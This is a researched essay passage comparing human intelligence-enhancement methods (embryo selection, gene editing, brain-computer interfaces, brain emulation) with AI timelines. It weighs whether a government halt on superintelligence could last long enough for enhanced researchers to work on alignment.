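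Advocates expect far more from these methods than from selection as companies now sell it. In the online discussion of *AI 2040* in July 2026, an advocate of reproductive genetics argued that the field would very likely be able to raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and that three to six standard deviations, or 45 to 90 points, was also pretty likely in the first generation. The main doubt was whether the benefits of many helpful variants keep adding up. This doubt is serious because scores are based on people with ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody has ever had nearly all the helpful ones. A figure like 90 points also has little clear meaning, because above a certain point IQ tests would have no one to compare such a person with.

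Even a gain of 30 IQ points would matter. If 10,000 children a year gained that much, about 1,600 of them would have IQs above 145, and about 230 would have IQs above 160. Without enhancement, the same number of births would produce one child above 160 every three years. Five years of enhanced births would supply the thousand exceptional researchers imagined in the previous section.

### Methods for adults

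Adult gene editing would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it has to change a brain that has already developed. Some of the variants that affect intelligence probably act before birth, so altering them in an adult might have no effect. The editing tools would also have to reach a large share of the brain's 86 billion neurons and make many changes in each without causing harm. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia successfully treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed for his own mutation. The editor corrected one letter of DNA in liver cells, which are much easier to reach than neurons.

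In the discussion of *AI 2040*, an early proponent of gene editing in adults called the original proposal "very overly optimistic". The proponent no longer thought it could work without big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery, and said a small project couldn't make progress on them. The proponent now thought enhancing adults was much harder than engineering embryos, and that engineering embryos was quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The proponent still wanted a huge research effort on adults and was starting an organisation to map out the possibilities.

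Brain-computer interfaces are further along as medicine but have not yet made a healthy person noticeably more intelligent. In 2023 an implant developed at Stanford let a woman who had lost clear speech communicate at 62 words a minute. This was a great improvement for her, but ordinary conversation is more than twice as fast. Such devices read out what someone already wants to say, and there is no obvious way to extend them to help people think of better ideas.

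A reader of *AI 2040* asked why it ignored companies such as Neuralink and Merge Labs, since brain-computer interfaces that raised ability by three or four standard deviations would radically change the world. One of the scenario's authors replied that he didn't expect gains that large, and that he would probably have written a different scenario if he did. The advocate of reproductive genetics also doubted that interfaces would do much. Their agreement is useful evidence because the advocate wants enhancement to succeed, though someone who favours one method may be too quick to dismiss another.

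Whole brain emulation could have the largest effect, and it would not require waiting for children to grow up. Once one emulation worked, its owners could run thousands of copies the next day if they had enough computers. But the technology is probably the furthest away. In 2024 scientists finished a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

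Brains are hard to emulate because of their size, and also because a wiring map leaves out much of how each cell responds and how connections change as an animal learns. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986 but still can't use it to reproduce all of the worm's behaviour. Emulating a human brain would require better microscopes and a far better understanding of neurons, so any date for it is little more than a guess.

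### How long the wait would be

A child conceived in 2027 will turn 25 around 2053. A few such children might do useful research at 18, but most would need several years of work after 25 before leading a laboratory. The child would be 12 in 2040, when the first superintelligence arrives in *AI 2040*.

The table shows how long a halt would have to last for the first enhanced people to reach 25, depending on when superintelligence would have arrived without the halt. It uses the old Metaculus date for children from laboratory-made eggs or sperm, and 2046 for heavily edited embryos, based on the estimate of "a couple of decades". The arrival date of 2030 comes from *AI 2040*, 2038 is Toby Ord's median for transformative AI, and 2058 is roughly when the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI at 50%. Transformative AI and AGI might come some years before superintelligence.

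| Method | Conceived | Aged 25 | Halt if due in 2030 | If due in 2038 | If due in 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection with today's scores | 2027 | 2053 | 23 years | 15 years | None |
| Laboratory-made eggs or sperm | 2035 | 2061 | 31 years | 23 years | 3 years |
| Heavily edited embryos | 2046 | 2072 | 42 years | 34 years | 14 years |

The methods that would make the most difference therefore need the longest halts. Parents can already buy the weakest one, but its gains alone are too small to justify waiting 23 years. The second row is also optimistic, because a first birth from laboratory-made eggs would not mean that iterated selection worked. If superintelligence is as close as the AI Futures Project now thinks, no child conceived from now on will help with it unless governments stop or greatly slow AI development.

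### Halting AI until people are enhanced

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and scientists to work on making people smarter during the halt. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky hopes the enhanced researchers would help mainly by solving alignment. It would be reasonable to build a superintelligence only after they had done so.

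Human enhancement would give a halt in AI development a purpose. Readers of *AI 2040* discussed a scenario in which governments shut down AI development, and one objected that the agreement would eventually break down and the race would resume where it had stopped. If enhancement during the halt had produced a generation of much better alignment researchers, the race would resume under better conditions. Another reader asked why the scenario didn't include human enhancement, which seems a fair question about any halt that lasts for decades. *HIA and X-risk part 1* also assumes that a halt would be unstable, so people would have to use it while it lasted.

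The plan's biggest weakness is that a halt may not last long enough. If an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of collapsing is 18% within ten years, 41% within 26 years and 60% within 45 years. The first selected children would be 25 after 26 years, and the first heavily edited children would be 25 after 45 years. The yearly chance of collapse could also rise as better algorithms let smaller groups build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

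One contributor thought that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips could by themselves delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a 15-year delay would be too short even for children selected now. A 30-year delay would be long enough for them, but slightly too short for the first children from laboratory-made eggs. One person who helped write the scenario worried that by 2040, after a long shutdown, a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips might be only a few years from fully automating AI research while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart.

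Governments would also have to keep enhancement going throughout a halt on superintelligence, and the two policies might not attract the same supporters. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence because it would change human life too much may object to engineered children for the same reason. Most countries that joined a halt would have to at least tolerate a technology that American fertility doctors currently say nobody should use. The children would also be free to choose unrelated careers, such as music.

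An effective method of enhancing adults would make Yudkowsky and Soares's plan far easier, because researchers who already understand today's alignment problems could use it. If scientists found one in ten years and spent five testing it, a halt that began in 2030 would need to last only until about 2042. The plan therefore depends more on research into adult enhancement, which has barely started, than on the companies now selling embryo scores.

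### Whether AI could speed up enhancement

Forecasts for enhancement usually assume that people will do the research at about the present pace. The reader who complained about the missing interfaces also pointed out that *AI 2040* describes about a decade of powerful AI without explaining what that AI does for other fields. AI could help find which genetic variants matter, design particles that carry editing tools into neurons, and trace the wiring in brain images. It already does much of the tracing, and the fly map would have taken far longer without it.

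This would make little difference for embryos, because faster research would not make children grow up faster. Suppose AI made the research ten times as fast, so that heavily edited embryos took two years instead of twenty. The first children would be conceived around 2029 and turn 25 in 2055. That is 17 years sooner than in the table, but it would still require a 25-year halt if superintelligence was due in 2030.

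AI could speed up methods for enhancing adults much more, because most of the delay there is research. Ten years of research might take one. Tests would still take years, because researchers have to watch healthy people's brains for harm that appears slowly, and experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells themselves. Many AI experiments, by contrast, finish in hours. An AI that could do a decade of neuroscience in a year would probably speed up AI research at least as much, so superintelligence would still come first.

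Human enhancement could arrive before superintelligence if governments limited what AI was used for. *AI 2040*'s main proposal, in which auditors monitor the large data centres, would give biologists about ten years of increasingly capable AI before superintelligence, which might be enough time to develop a treatment that enhances adults. However, inspectors would have to distinguish neuroscience from AI research, and the same model can do both. Brain research might also reveal methods that AI developers could use.

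If AI could do that much for neuroscience, it might also do a good deal of alignment research, leaving less for enhanced people to do. Enhanced people could still be valuable for checking the AI's work, since people who can't follow an argument for why a system is safe have to take it on trust. Checking requires understanding a proof or an experiment, which is easier than inventing one, so even moderate enhancement of living adults might help.
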